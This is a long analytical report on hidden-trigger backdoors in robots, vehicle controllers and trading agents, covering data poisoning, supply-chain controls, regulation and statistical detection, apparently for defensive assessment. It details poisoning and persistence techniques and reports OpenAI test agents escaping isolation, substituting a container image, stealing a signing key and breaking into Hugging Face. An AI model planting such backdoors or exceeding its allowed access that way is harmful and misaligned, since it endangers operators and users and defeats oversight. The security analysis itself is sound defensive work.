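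*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) provides some evidence that a backdoor would survive fine-tuning. The researchers found the parts of a vision-language-action model that change least during fine-tuning and put the backdoor only there. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a customer would. The trigger still worked 95.3% and 91.7% of the time on two simulated benchmarks, and 79.8% of the time in tasks with real robots. After the same fine-tuning, the trigger from an earlier attack, BadVLA, worked between 31.7% and 39.4% of the time. The backdoored models completed 95.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 96.4% for standard models, a difference few customers would notice.

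Other backdoors survive less well. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, the *MetaBackdoor* trigger worked about 40% of the time. That is still a serious weakness, but the trigger is too unreliable for an attacker who needs every copy to fail at once.

A shared model file can also carry a backdoor in its structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes model files containing program logic that changes the model's internal activity only when the trigger appears. Every service that reuses the file inherits the logic. The tests covered tasks such as image search and answering questions about images, so the effect on a robot is unknown.

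### Ten trading agents on one news feed

A shared backdoor can defeat a limit that works for one firm. In the earlier example, capping the victim's order at 20,000 shares made the attack unprofitable. Suppose ten firms each use a trading agent with that cap, and all the agents are built on the same model and read the same news feed. If a phrase in the feed makes every agent buy 20,000 shares, the total is 200,000. With the same costs as before, the attacker gains $12,000, even though every firm enforced its limit.

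The attacker breaks even if four of the ten agents buy, and loses $6,000 if only one does. The agents may well react differently, because their instructions, cash and existing holdings differ from firm to firm. Each firm would see one modest purchase, so only the exchange or a regulator could easily notice that ten agents had bought at the same moment.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for language-model agents in commerce and finance, makes the same point about agents without backdoors. Agents built on similar models may respond alike to false news, and spending limits on each agent can't prevent this because every trade may be permitted. The review also cites an ordinary software flaw in the launch system of Virtuals, a platform for creating AI agents, that could have affected every agent launched through it.

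The example remains a calculation, since none of the trading studies tested a backdoored language-model agent.

### Harm before anyone can step in

How quickly harm happens depends on the machine and its task, whether the cause is a hidden trigger, malware or an honest mistake. A car can crash within a second of a wrong command, while a slow robot behind a fence gives people time to react. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes the possible consequences of attacks on robots as "immediate, irreversible", and Mao and colleagues point out that many agents' blockchain payments are irreversible too.

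Recovery may take longer than the attack. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) notes that repairing a model means taking it offline, which is impractical for robots that run continuously. If all of a factory's arms used the same backdoored model, the operators would have to stop the line or keep using machines they no longer trusted. Restoring an earlier version would shorten the stoppage, but only if the operators could be sure which version was clean.

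### Cheaper ways to do the same damage

Most attackers have easier options than planting a backdoor. The table compares them, assuming a competent attacker and a victim with ordinary security.

| Attack | Access needed beforehand | Cost at the moment of attack | Persistence | Reach | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger | Influence over training data, the training run, the model file or a component | Low for an object or phrase; none for a date | Until someone replaces the model; may survive fine-tuning | Every copy that receives the trigger | Sensor or feed records of a harmless-looking signal; no readable rule in the weights |
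| Adversarial example | None to the victim's system, but usually many queries or a similar model to practise on | The crafted input must work from the right distance and angle | May stop working after an update | Copies of the model, and sometimes other models | The crafted object or data |
| Malware | A way to install software | Low | Until someone removes it | Every infected machine | Files, running programs and network records |
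| Remote access | A password or an unpatched flaw | The attacker must be connected and give commands | Until the owner closes the route | One machine, or the whole fleet through the maker's servers | Login and network records |
| Prompt injection | None | Low: text where the model will read it | While the text is in view or in the agent's memory | Any model that reads the text and obeys | Readable instructions |
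| Insider sabotage | A job with the right permissions | Low | Until colleagues notice | Whatever the insider can change | Access logs and the history of the code |

Prompt injection is probably the easiest way to attack a system that reads text, because the attacker doesn't have to influence its training. However, an investigator can read the injected instruction, and the developer can train the next version to refuse it. An attacker who uses an adversarial example instead has to search for one. That search is harder when outsiders can't query the system, as was the case for 36.5% of respondents in the survey by Grosse and colleagues.

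Malware is the closest alternative to a backdoor in a trained network. An attacker who can alter a car's software can add a few lines that make the car accelerate at eight o'clock on a chosen date. This code would work far more reliably than a trained network and would also reach every copy of the software. But an engineer can read those lines, so a backdoor is worth the extra effort only if the attacker expects someone to inspect the software.

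The same reasoning applies to insiders. An employee who wants to harm the company can delete data or corrupt a training run today. Reese and colleagues mention news reports that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. A backdoor would let such a person resign first and cause the harm a year later, when nobody would connect it to them, but an insider who is angry and in a hurry would gain nothing from the delay.

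Another objection is that published attacks depend on access that real attackers seldom have. Liu and colleagues made this point about the training server, and the survey supports it for training data. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. But some of the attacks described earlier need 1% of the data or less, and an attacker who supplies the model doesn't need the customer's data.

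### What practitioners consider realistic

Grosse and colleagues asked survey respondents what access outsiders have to their systems, which gives a rough measure of how many systems each attack could reach. Only 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, which a standard backdoor attack requires. About seven times as many, 34.6%, gave outsiders the access needed to use adversarial examples against a model whose internals they can't see.

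The 4.7% probably underestimates exposure to backdoors, because it leaves out public data and people who fine-tune a backdoored model from someone else. Among respondents who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, at least 42% had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it earlier. The survey dates from 2023, before language-model agents were common, and it describes opportunities for attack, not attempts.

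Surveys show moderate concern. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports ratings of several attacks, with 139 answers for each. Poisoning averaged 2.37, adversarial examples 1.99 and backdoors 1.76, while an item included as a sanity check averaged 0.26. The rating for backdoors was statistically significantly lower than for poisoning, but not than for adversarial examples (p = 0.31). Opinions about backdoors also varied more than those about poisoning. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) cites an earlier finding that practitioners worried most about poisoning and the theft of their models.

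Mao and colleagues rank prompt injection, false data from tools, tools that alter a transaction, and compromised plugins among the most immediate risks for financial agents. They call a model backdoor that defeats a spending check "more speculative" because they found little direct evidence for it. Their judgement comes from reviewing published work, but it is consistent with the practitioners' answers. Because a compromised plugin is a supply-chain attack, their ranking gives a trading firm good reason to check its suppliers even if the firm dismisses the threat of a backdoored model.

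### The record of real incidents

None of these sources reports a confirmed hidden trigger in a deployed car, robot or trading controller. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote of AI models in general that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, lists backdoor demonstrations that mostly took place in simulators. One exception, the TrojanRobot experiment, also used a real robot arm.

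None of these works is a systematic check of accident investigations, incident databases or cases brought by financial regulators. They support the claim that this literature contains no confirmed case, but not the stronger claim that no case exists.

Reese and colleagues describe real attacks that partly resemble this threat. Attackers have uploaded model files containing malicious code to a public repository, and the code runs when someone opens the file. Others have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by gradually changing what it learns. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, which would have let a criminal alter them. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, and nothing suggests that they changed a model.

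The malicious model files are evidence for both sides. They confirm that attackers use the model supply chain, but those attackers chose ordinary code that ran immediately when they could have distributed a backdoored network. We would expect this if hidden triggers currently offer most criminals a poor return.

A successful backdoor would look like an accident, so the lack of confirmed cases proves little, but it also isn't evidence that attacks are happening. Reese and colleagues expect the incentive to attack to grow as more critical systems use AI. The incident record cannot yet confirm or refute this forecast.

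### Differences in kind and in degree

Four of the five premises differ from ordinary risks only in degree. Companies also rely on outsiders for ordinary software, normal tests miss many other faults, identical programs share errors, and all sorts of machines can hurt people quickly. The fifth premise, that the attacker chooses the moment, makes this risk different in kind from an accident, but not from other deliberate attacks.

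A backdoor in a model's weights differs in kind from malware because no one can find the malicious rule by reading the program. Comparing versions doesn't help much either, because two training runs produce networks that differ in almost every number, while two versions of a program differ in a few lines. If an attacker edits only ten neurons, though, someone with the original file could easily spot the change. The distinction is also less clear for HAMLOCK and the architectural backdoors, which put part of the rule in a circuit or in program logic that an expert could examine.

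A hidden trigger differs from adversarial examples and prompt injection because it has no effect on a model without the backdoor. The attacker can therefore display the trigger in public, and only someone who knows about the backdoor will recognise it as an attack.

These advantages matter most to an attacker who can wait, such as a government preparing to disable another country's lorries in a future war.

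## What can supply-chain controls prevent?

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor by testing or inspecting a controller can still ask where the controller came from and who could have changed it. Supply-chain controls provide part of the answer. Each control proves something narrow, such as that a file has not changed since a certain company signed it, and buyers can easily assume it proves more than that.

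Suppose a company that makes delivery vans builds its driving model from outside parts. It takes a research laboratory's base model from a public repository, and a contractor fine-tunes that model on recorded drives. The van maker then trains the model further in another supplier's simulator and installs it in its vans. Google (2025) warns that attackers can exploit a similar division of labour in language models, where different teams or companies train the base model, fine-tune it and build it into a product.

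A backdoor could enter the van maker's model in four ways:

- Someone swaps a file in transit, for example by replacing the contractor's weights before the van maker downloads them.
- An intruder compromises a training system and alters the contractor's training run.
- An honest supplier uses poisoned inputs. The contractor follows every procedure but has bought recorded drives that contain a trigger, or has started from a backdoored base model.
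- A malicious supplier plants the backdoor itself.

### What a signature proves

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one weight in the model gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the contractor reads the hash to the van maker over the phone, the van maker can compare it with the hash of the file it received. A hash on the same web page as the file gives much less protection, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

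Model signing removes the need for the phone call. The contractor signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. A model usually consists of several files, such as weights and configuration settings. The signing program calculates a hash hᵢ for each file fᵢ, lists the hashes in a manifest M, and signs the manifest to produce the signature σ. The van maker accepts the model if

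$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, M, \sigma) = \text{valid} \quad \text{and} \quad H(f_i) = h_i \ \text{for every } i$$

where H is the hash function. When both conditions hold, the files are the ones that the holder of the private key signed. A swapped file fails the check.

The formula does not depend on what the model does, so the signature is valid even if an intruder altered the training run before the contractor signed the result, the recorded drives were poisoned, or the contractor planted the backdoor. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists "model or dataset poisoning" among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but this is true only of changes made after signing. A signature on the model also does not cover the chip that runs it, where the HAMLOCK attack puts part of its backdoor.

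A signature is also reliable only while the signing key stays secret. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to avoid storing a key for years by using Sigstore, a signing service. Sigstore gives the training program a certificate that is tied to the identity of the developer or the training job and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, which can expose a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name, but only if someone reads the log. An insider who alters the training job itself will still get a genuine certificate for the result.

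The OpenSSF work is usable but new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025, and the format followed in June. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still lists its development status as "Alpha". NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

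OpenSSF also describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Automatic signing will probably reach far more models than asking each author to manage a key. But it protects a model only from the upload onward, so someone who steals an author's password could presumably upload an altered model and get it signed. Authors can avoid this problem by signing with a separate key before they upload.

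The van maker's supply chain needs a signature check at each handoff. The contractor should verify the laboratory's signature on the base weights, the van maker should verify the contractor's signature, and each van should verify the van maker's signature before it loads a new model. If the contractor skips its check and trains on swapped base weights, every later signature will still be valid.

### Records of how the model was built

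A build record shows who built a file, by what process and from which inputs. The best-known framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). It was written for software, but its definitions cover any digital file, so a company can treat a training run as the build and the weights as the product.

SLSA has three build levels. At Level 1 a record of the build exists, but anyone could forge it. At Level 2 a hosted build platform produces and signs the record, which prevents tampering after the build. At Level 3 the platform must also stop separate runs from influencing one another and keep its signing key away from the code it runs. According to the specification, forging a Level 3 record requires an exploit beyond the abilities of most attackers.

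A Level 3 record would show the van maker which training script and platform produced the contractor's weights. This helps against a compromised training system. The file will not match the record if an intruder edits the finished weights, as in the InfrectroRL attack, or if an employee trains a backdoored model on a private machine and passes it off as the official one. The van maker can spot a change of script or dataset only if it knew beforehand what the contractor was supposed to use.

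The nearest precedent in ordinary software is the attack on SolarWinds, an American software company. Intruders compromised its build platform and installed a program that added malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA's higher levels aim to make such an attack harder but do not make it impossible.

A level applies to one build and not to its inputs, a gap that matters more for models than for most software. The contractor's fine-tuned model could reach Level 3 even if nobody knows how the laboratory trained the base weights. The designers chose this because requiring every input to reach the same level would force everyone to start with the earliest suppliers. Platforms also have to list the inputs only on a "best-effort" basis, so a poisoned dataset might be missing from an otherwise genuine record.

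The specification does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, although it can push the malicious part of an open-source program into public source code, where someone might notice it. A backdoor in a model is harder to notice, because the malicious behaviour might come from a few hundred recorded drives in a dataset that the contractor never publishes.

SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. Two more tracks, for build environments and dependencies, were still in development. The dependency track could be the more useful for learned controllers, because their base weights and datasets are dependencies.

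### Ingredient lists

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. For ordinary software, these are mainly libraries and their versions. A bill of materials for AI also lists models and datasets. The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with entries for what a model was trained on and how the data was collected. CycloneDX has had entries for machine-learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023.

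These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. Suppose the laboratory announces that its base model contains a backdoor. A van maker with an accurate bill of materials can find every van whose model was derived from those weights, even if the contractor has renamed the file. Without the list, the van maker has to ask the contractor, who may have gone out of business.

The list does not stop a backdoor from getting in. An honest contractor who doesn't know a dataset is poisoned will list it anyway, and a malicious one can leave it out. Sharif, in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic verification. A supplier can sign the list separately, but the signature proves only who made the claims, which could still be false.

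The formats are still changing. SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that some features might change. It had apparently not announced a final version by September 2026. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new profiles for safety, hardware, services, supply chains and operations, updates to the AI and dataset profiles, and 76 types of relationship that a record can express, up from 59. The draft of a new edition of ISO/IEC 5962, the international standard based on SPDX, also includes the AI and dataset profiles, according to the table of contents published by ISO. If ISO adopts them, a van maker could more easily demand such a list in a contract.

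### Isolation and separation of duties

An isolated training system accepts only approved inputs, has little or no connection to the internet, and keeps each run separate. Separation of duties means no single person can change the training code, approve the change and sign the resulting model. In an example from SLSA, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change.

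A second reviewer can also catch a suspicious reward function or an unexplained dataset in a training script. But nobody can review a billion weights by reading them, or watch ten thousand hours of recorded drives, so separation of duties protects training code much better than it protects data or weights.

Isolation can fail in ways its designers did not expect, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Its technical report describes AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills on systems meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and many runs used the same credentials for it. The agents used the service to exchange messages between runs, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. A SLSA Level 3 platform is supposed to prevent runs from communicating in this way.

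Some of the agents also attacked OpenAI's supply chain. They made Artifactory store an altered container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) under a trusted image's name. A later run that requested the trusted image by name could have received the altered one. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another run had used the altered image. A run that requested the image by its hash instead of its name would have rejected the substitute. Requesting files by hash would also protect a training run that downloads its libraries and base weights from an internal store.

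Agents also obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign login credentials and made themselves administrators with it. This key did not sign models, but an intruder who steals a model-signing key could do as much damage, because every altered model would pass the signature check. This is a good reason to keep model-signing keys outside the training system.

For the van maker, isolation is least useful against the simulator supplier. Isolation can stop the simulator from opening other files or contacting its supplier, but a malicious simulator can plant a trigger through its normal output without doing either.

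### Training the model again

The van maker could ask the contractor for its code and data and repeat the fine-tuning on its own machines. Programmers do something similar when they build the same program on two independent platforms and check that the files match exactly. Training runs seldom match exactly, because random numbers and the order of parallel calculations affect the weights. The van maker would therefore have to compare how the two models behave, and a backdoor is designed to go undetected in that comparison.

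The van maker is safer installing the retrained model instead of the contractor's. Then neither an intruder's edits to the contractor's weights nor a backdoor trained with data the contractor withheld will reach the vans. The van maker also picks its own random numbers for the retraining, so the contractor can't hide a backdoor in them, which Goldwasser and colleagues showed was possible for some learning algorithms.

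Retraining from the same inputs can reproduce the same backdoor. If the recorded drives are poisoned, or both training runs use a malicious library like the one Vyas and colleagues built, both models will learn the trigger. Repeated software builds have similar limits, according to SLSA. They do not address bad source code or dependencies, and one attack can compromise all of them if they share vulnerable software.

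A malicious contractor could hand over the poisoned data, but this would still help because an inspector can examine driving recordings more easily than model weights. Retraining the base model as well would remove another source of risk, but few van makers could afford it or obtain the laboratory's data. A contractor may also refuse to share recordings it considers a trade secret.

The table matches the controls to the four cases. It assumes that the van maker checks the signatures and records it receives.

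| Control | File swapped in transit | Compromised training system | Honest supplier, poisoned inputs | Malicious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash received separately | Stops it | Catches only later changes | No protection | No protection |
| Model signature | Stops it if the key is safe | Catches only changes after signing | No protection | No protection |
| Build record at SLSA Level 3 | Stops it | Makes it much harder | May identify the inputs | Shows the script that ran, but the supplier chose it |
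| Bill of materials | No protection | No protection | Helps to find affected vans later | Little help, because the supplier writes it |
| Isolated training | No protection | Makes it harder | No protection | No protection |
| Separation of duties | No protection | Hinders a lone insider | Little help | Hinders one dishonest employee, not a dishonest company |
| Retraining by the buyer | Stops it for the contractor's weights | Stops it if the buyer's own system is clean | No protection if the inputs are the same | Removes a backdoor from the weights but not from the data |

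### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of model weights, so the van maker would probably get its base model there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for the answers to their hacking test. The incident shows how much a buyer can know after an intruder has been inside a repository.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, and so ran code on the company's machines. According to OpenAI's report, its agents ran code on 41 machines between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers.

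People who download models from Hugging Face most need to know whether any had been altered. On 16 July, the company said it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications that users host on the site). It made a stronger claim about its container images and published software packages, calling them "verified clean". The company did not explain in its disclosure how it had checked the models, and it was still assessing customer data.

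Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 28 July. According to the passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

OpenAI's report says the company's agents wrote to public dataset repositories on the site to pass commands and store stolen data, which is different from altering data that other people train on. The agents also modified a private source-code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed without being merged or released.

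The official accounts therefore support the statement that Hugging Face found no altered models, but they do not independently prove that every model file on the site is unchanged. They also do not cover backdoors that publishers had put into their own models before July.

The private repository also shows a weakness in code review. Proposing the change was enough to start Hugging Face's automatic tests, which ran a small program that contacted an outside server. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have kept the code out of the product, but the tests would still have run it. If the machines that run the tests can reach a training system or a signing key, an attacker may not need approval.

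Suppose the van maker's contractor had downloaded the base weights on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A signature made with a key that the laboratory kept elsewhere would have shown whether the file was genuine, even if the repository had been tampered with. A hash recorded at an earlier download would have worked almost as well. Without either, the contractor would have had no warning for four days and would then have had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

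Stolen user accounts would have been a simpler route to a model than the servers. According to OpenAI's report, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. Anyone with one of these credentials could presumably upload a new version of that user's models, and it would look like an ordinary update. The agents were looking for test answers, so the incident does not show how well this would work for planting a backdoor.

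A van maker can protect itself from later changes at Hugging Face by keeping its own copy of the weights, recording the hash, and not automatically fetching the newest version. However, these steps also preserve any backdoor that was already in the first copy.

### What the rules require

Most rules that apply to vehicles and finance cover software suppliers in general. The table shows the position in late 2026.

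| Rule | Reach | Timing | Names poisoned data or models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicles in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Vehicle electronics and software; voluntary | Published in 2021 | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles; voluntary | Published in December 2024 | Covers datasets, mainly as a safety matter |
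| US connected-vehicle rule | Passenger vehicles with Chinese or Russian software | Software from model year 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems; not directly cars, and not ordinary trading systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Since January 2025 | No |
| Bank model-risk guidance | Banks | United States from 2011, United Kingdom from 2024 | No |

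UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a vehicle type. The manufacturer must run a security management system, identify risks from suppliers and show how it manages them. One annex lists threats, including parts or software engineered to permit an attack. A backdoored driving model fits that description, so an approval authority could ask the van maker about it. But the annex was written with conventional electronics and software in mind, and a manufacturer could comply without asking who supplied its training data.

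Manufacturers often use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet the regulation. Under this standard, they assess a supplier's security capability and agree in writing who is responsible for each security task. The van maker could use such an agreement to demand signed weights and a build record, though the standard does not specifically require either for a model.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals more directly with how learned controllers are made. It covers the safety of AI in vehicles over its whole life, including how developers specify, collect and check datasets. It mainly addresses poor performance and malfunctions, rather than an adversary who wants the system to perform well until a chosen moment. Its data requirements might expose a supplier's poor practices, but a careful attacker would try to meet them.

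The American rule, which the Commerce Department adopted in January 2025, is based instead on who the supplier is. From model year 2027, it bans certain software for communications and automated driving if the supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the direction of China or Russia. It covers passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, which would include many small vans. Against a malicious supplier in one of those countries, this is the strongest control in the table, because it keeps the product out of the vehicle even if nobody finds the backdoor.

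The rule would not stop an honest American contractor from using a poisoned dataset. It applies to software that runs in the vehicle, so it appears not to cover a simulator used only for training. It is less clear whether the rule covers openly published Chinese weights. It exempts some open-source software, which it defines by the availability of human-readable source code, and weights are not readable in that sense.

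Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule in the table that explicitly addresses the problem. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against "data poisoning" and "model poisoning". It defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which describes a backdoored base model almost exactly.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act puts vehicle type-approval laws on a separate list and leaves the detailed requirements to future rules under those laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes those rules. Article 15 also does not cover ordinary trading systems, because the Act's list of high-risk financial uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, but not trading.

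Providers of the systems that Article 15 does cover have more time to prepare. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

For a trading agent, the most relevant European law on suppliers is DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. It requires banks, investment firms and trading venues to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, check suppliers before signing, and consider whether they depend too heavily on one of them. Contracts for important functions must give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier. These rights could help a firm obtain a supplier's training records, if the contract is specific enough.

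SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance that American bank regulators issued in 2011, calls for people independent of a model's developers to test and challenge it, even when the model comes from a vendor. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out similar principles for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Both are meant mainly to catch models that are wrong or misused. When a vendor keeps details secret, SR 11-7 suggests that banks rely more on comparing results and testing how the model responds to changed inputs. Those checks are sensible for a model that has not been tampered with, but they will usually miss a trigger that the bank has not thought of.

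Neither approach fits freely downloaded models well. DORA's supplier duties depend on a contract, and a trading firm that downloads open weights from a public repository may have no contract with the people who trained them. The firm still has a general duty to manage technology risk, but it has no supplier to audit. Bank model-risk guidance also doesn't cover hedge funds and specialist trading firms that are not part of a bank.

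## What can training-data controls prevent?

Signatures and build records do little when an honest supplier trains on poisoned data. Access controls help by limiting who can add or change data, and content checks help by looking for signs of poisoning in the data itself. But an authorised robot operator can still upload a poisoned demonstration despite access controls, and an intruder can evade content checks by replacing a harmless recording with a poisoned one after reviewers have approved it.

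### Controlling who can change the data

Suppose the van maker keeps its recorded drives in a shared store. Once reviewers approve a set of recordings, software can hash every file and list the hashes in a manifest, much as model signing does for weights. The training program then requests that exact version and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A correction creates a new version and leaves the old one intact, so an engineer can list what changed.

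A contributor record names the people who recorded, uploaded and labelled each drive. If one of them turns out to be malicious, the company can remove everything that person supplied and find the controllers trained on it. But an attacker who steals an account will appear in the record under the account owner's name.

If the van maker stores labels separately from actions and rewards and restricts each account's write access, a worker at a labelling firm cannot make the edits that Chen and colleagues' attack requires.

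These controls work differently for each kind of data. A car can sign its driving log as it records, so that any later change can be detected. The signature doesn't help if an attacker staged the scene in front of the car. In a robot demonstration, the operator produces the observations and the actions together, so a recording can contain both trigger and payload before anyone hashes it.

Suppliers of historical market data sometimes correct old prices, so a trading firm should keep each version it trains on and examine what changed. Comparing two suppliers' data can expose a falsified price, but not a pattern that the attacker created by trading, because both suppliers recorded those trades correctly.

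The training program often creates rewards and simulator output during the run and then discards them, so they may never exist as a fixed dataset. The developer can instead hash the reward code and the simulator, save the random seeds, and repeat part of the run to compare the results. If the simulation is repeatable, a mismatch suggests that someone edited the original records. But a malicious simulator would produce the same poisoned output both times.

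### Data that changed after review

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how easily a dataset can change when its version isn't fixed. LAION-400M is a list of captions and web addresses for about 400 million images, which each user downloads. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought one could put a different picture behind the old caption.

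At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or a similar dataset, COYO-700M, for $60. Compiling COYO-700M's list of images took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought several domains to count downloads, but did not serve poisoned images from them. They tested poisoning by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. This made a model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time, but did not create a backdoor with a reusable trigger. They also searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

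Checking hashes prevents this substitution, but it also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Nine months after LAION-400M came out, about 183 million of its images had changed, and a strict check would have rejected all of them. Hashes also have no effect if they go unchecked. Two older collections of face pictures included hashes, but nearly all the programs for downloading them didn't check the hashes. A company that stores its own copy of the data, instead of a list of links, avoids the problem of harmless changes.

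Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that hashes would not stop. Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its English articles twice a month, and its software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Volunteers might undo the edit within minutes, but the published copy would still contain it, and a hash would only confirm that the poisoned text had not changed since publication. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to reverse the bad ones. A shared collection of robot demonstrations could hold back new uploads in the same way.

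### Why a small percentage is weak protection

A dataset that is 99.999% clean can still contain enough poison to plant a backdoor. The lowest poisoning rate for *SleeperNets* was 0.0006%. In an illustrative training run of 10 million steps, that would be 60 steps. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the attacker has altered six seconds out of 278 hours of driving. (This assumes that the same rate would work in a longer run.)

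Random inspection would probably miss those steps. If an inspector examines a share f of the data, the chance of including at least one of the 60 is

$$1-(1-f)^{60}$$

To raise this to 95%, the inspector would have to examine about 490,000 steps, or 4.9% of the data, and be able to recognise a poisoned step when they saw one.

The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published evidence of this for language models in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, so that the models would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase.

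With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack failed with 100 documents. The amount of clean data also made little difference in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones they needed.

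Poisoning 250 steps may not be enough for every controller. Each of the 250 poisoned documents in the main experiment held hundreds of tokens of gibberish, and together they came to about 420,000 tokens, whereas a step in a driving log holds one action. The payload was also very simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent's malicious actions, needs more data.

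Controllers also learn under different conditions from language models. A text trigger is the same string every time, whereas a rider or an overtaking car looks different each time it appears. In reinforcement learning, the controller generates new experience as it trains, and the rewards for normal driving may compete with the payload. Controllers that copy recorded actions are closer to language models, but in Dai and colleagues' tests on such controllers, the Baffle attack usually failed to produce the chosen action, even with 10% of the data poisoned. Estimating how many poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore requires experiments on the same kind of controller.

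### Two statistical checks, step by step

Content checks have to find a few bad examples among many good ones. In *Malice in Agentland*, four models that screened for harmful content flagged fewer than 8% of the poisoned examples. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned examples in the training data can submit 272 if the filter removes 8% of them. If the filter removed 90%, the attacker would have to submit 2,500, which contributor limits might prevent.

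Statistical checks examine how a network responds to each example, so they don't depend on an example looking harmful. One such method, called spectral signatures, works as follows:

1. Train a controller on the suspect data.
2. Run every example through it and record the activity of a late layer as a list of numbers, hᵢ.
3. Group the examples by action, such as accelerating or braking, and calculate the average activity h̄ of each group.
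4. Find the direction v in which the activity within a group varies most.
5. Score each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$s_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

The method works if the trigger produces activity distinctive enough to account for much of the variation. Suppose a share ε of a group is poisoned, and the average activity of the poisoned examples differs from that of the clean ones by Δ standard deviations. The poison then increases the variance in the direction of that difference by a fraction of about ε(1 − ε)Δ². With 1% poisoned and a difference of three standard deviations, the increase is only 9%. An ordinary difference, such as that between light and heavy traffic, could easily produce more variation. If only 0.0006% were poisoned, with the same difference in activity, the increase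 would be about 0.005%.

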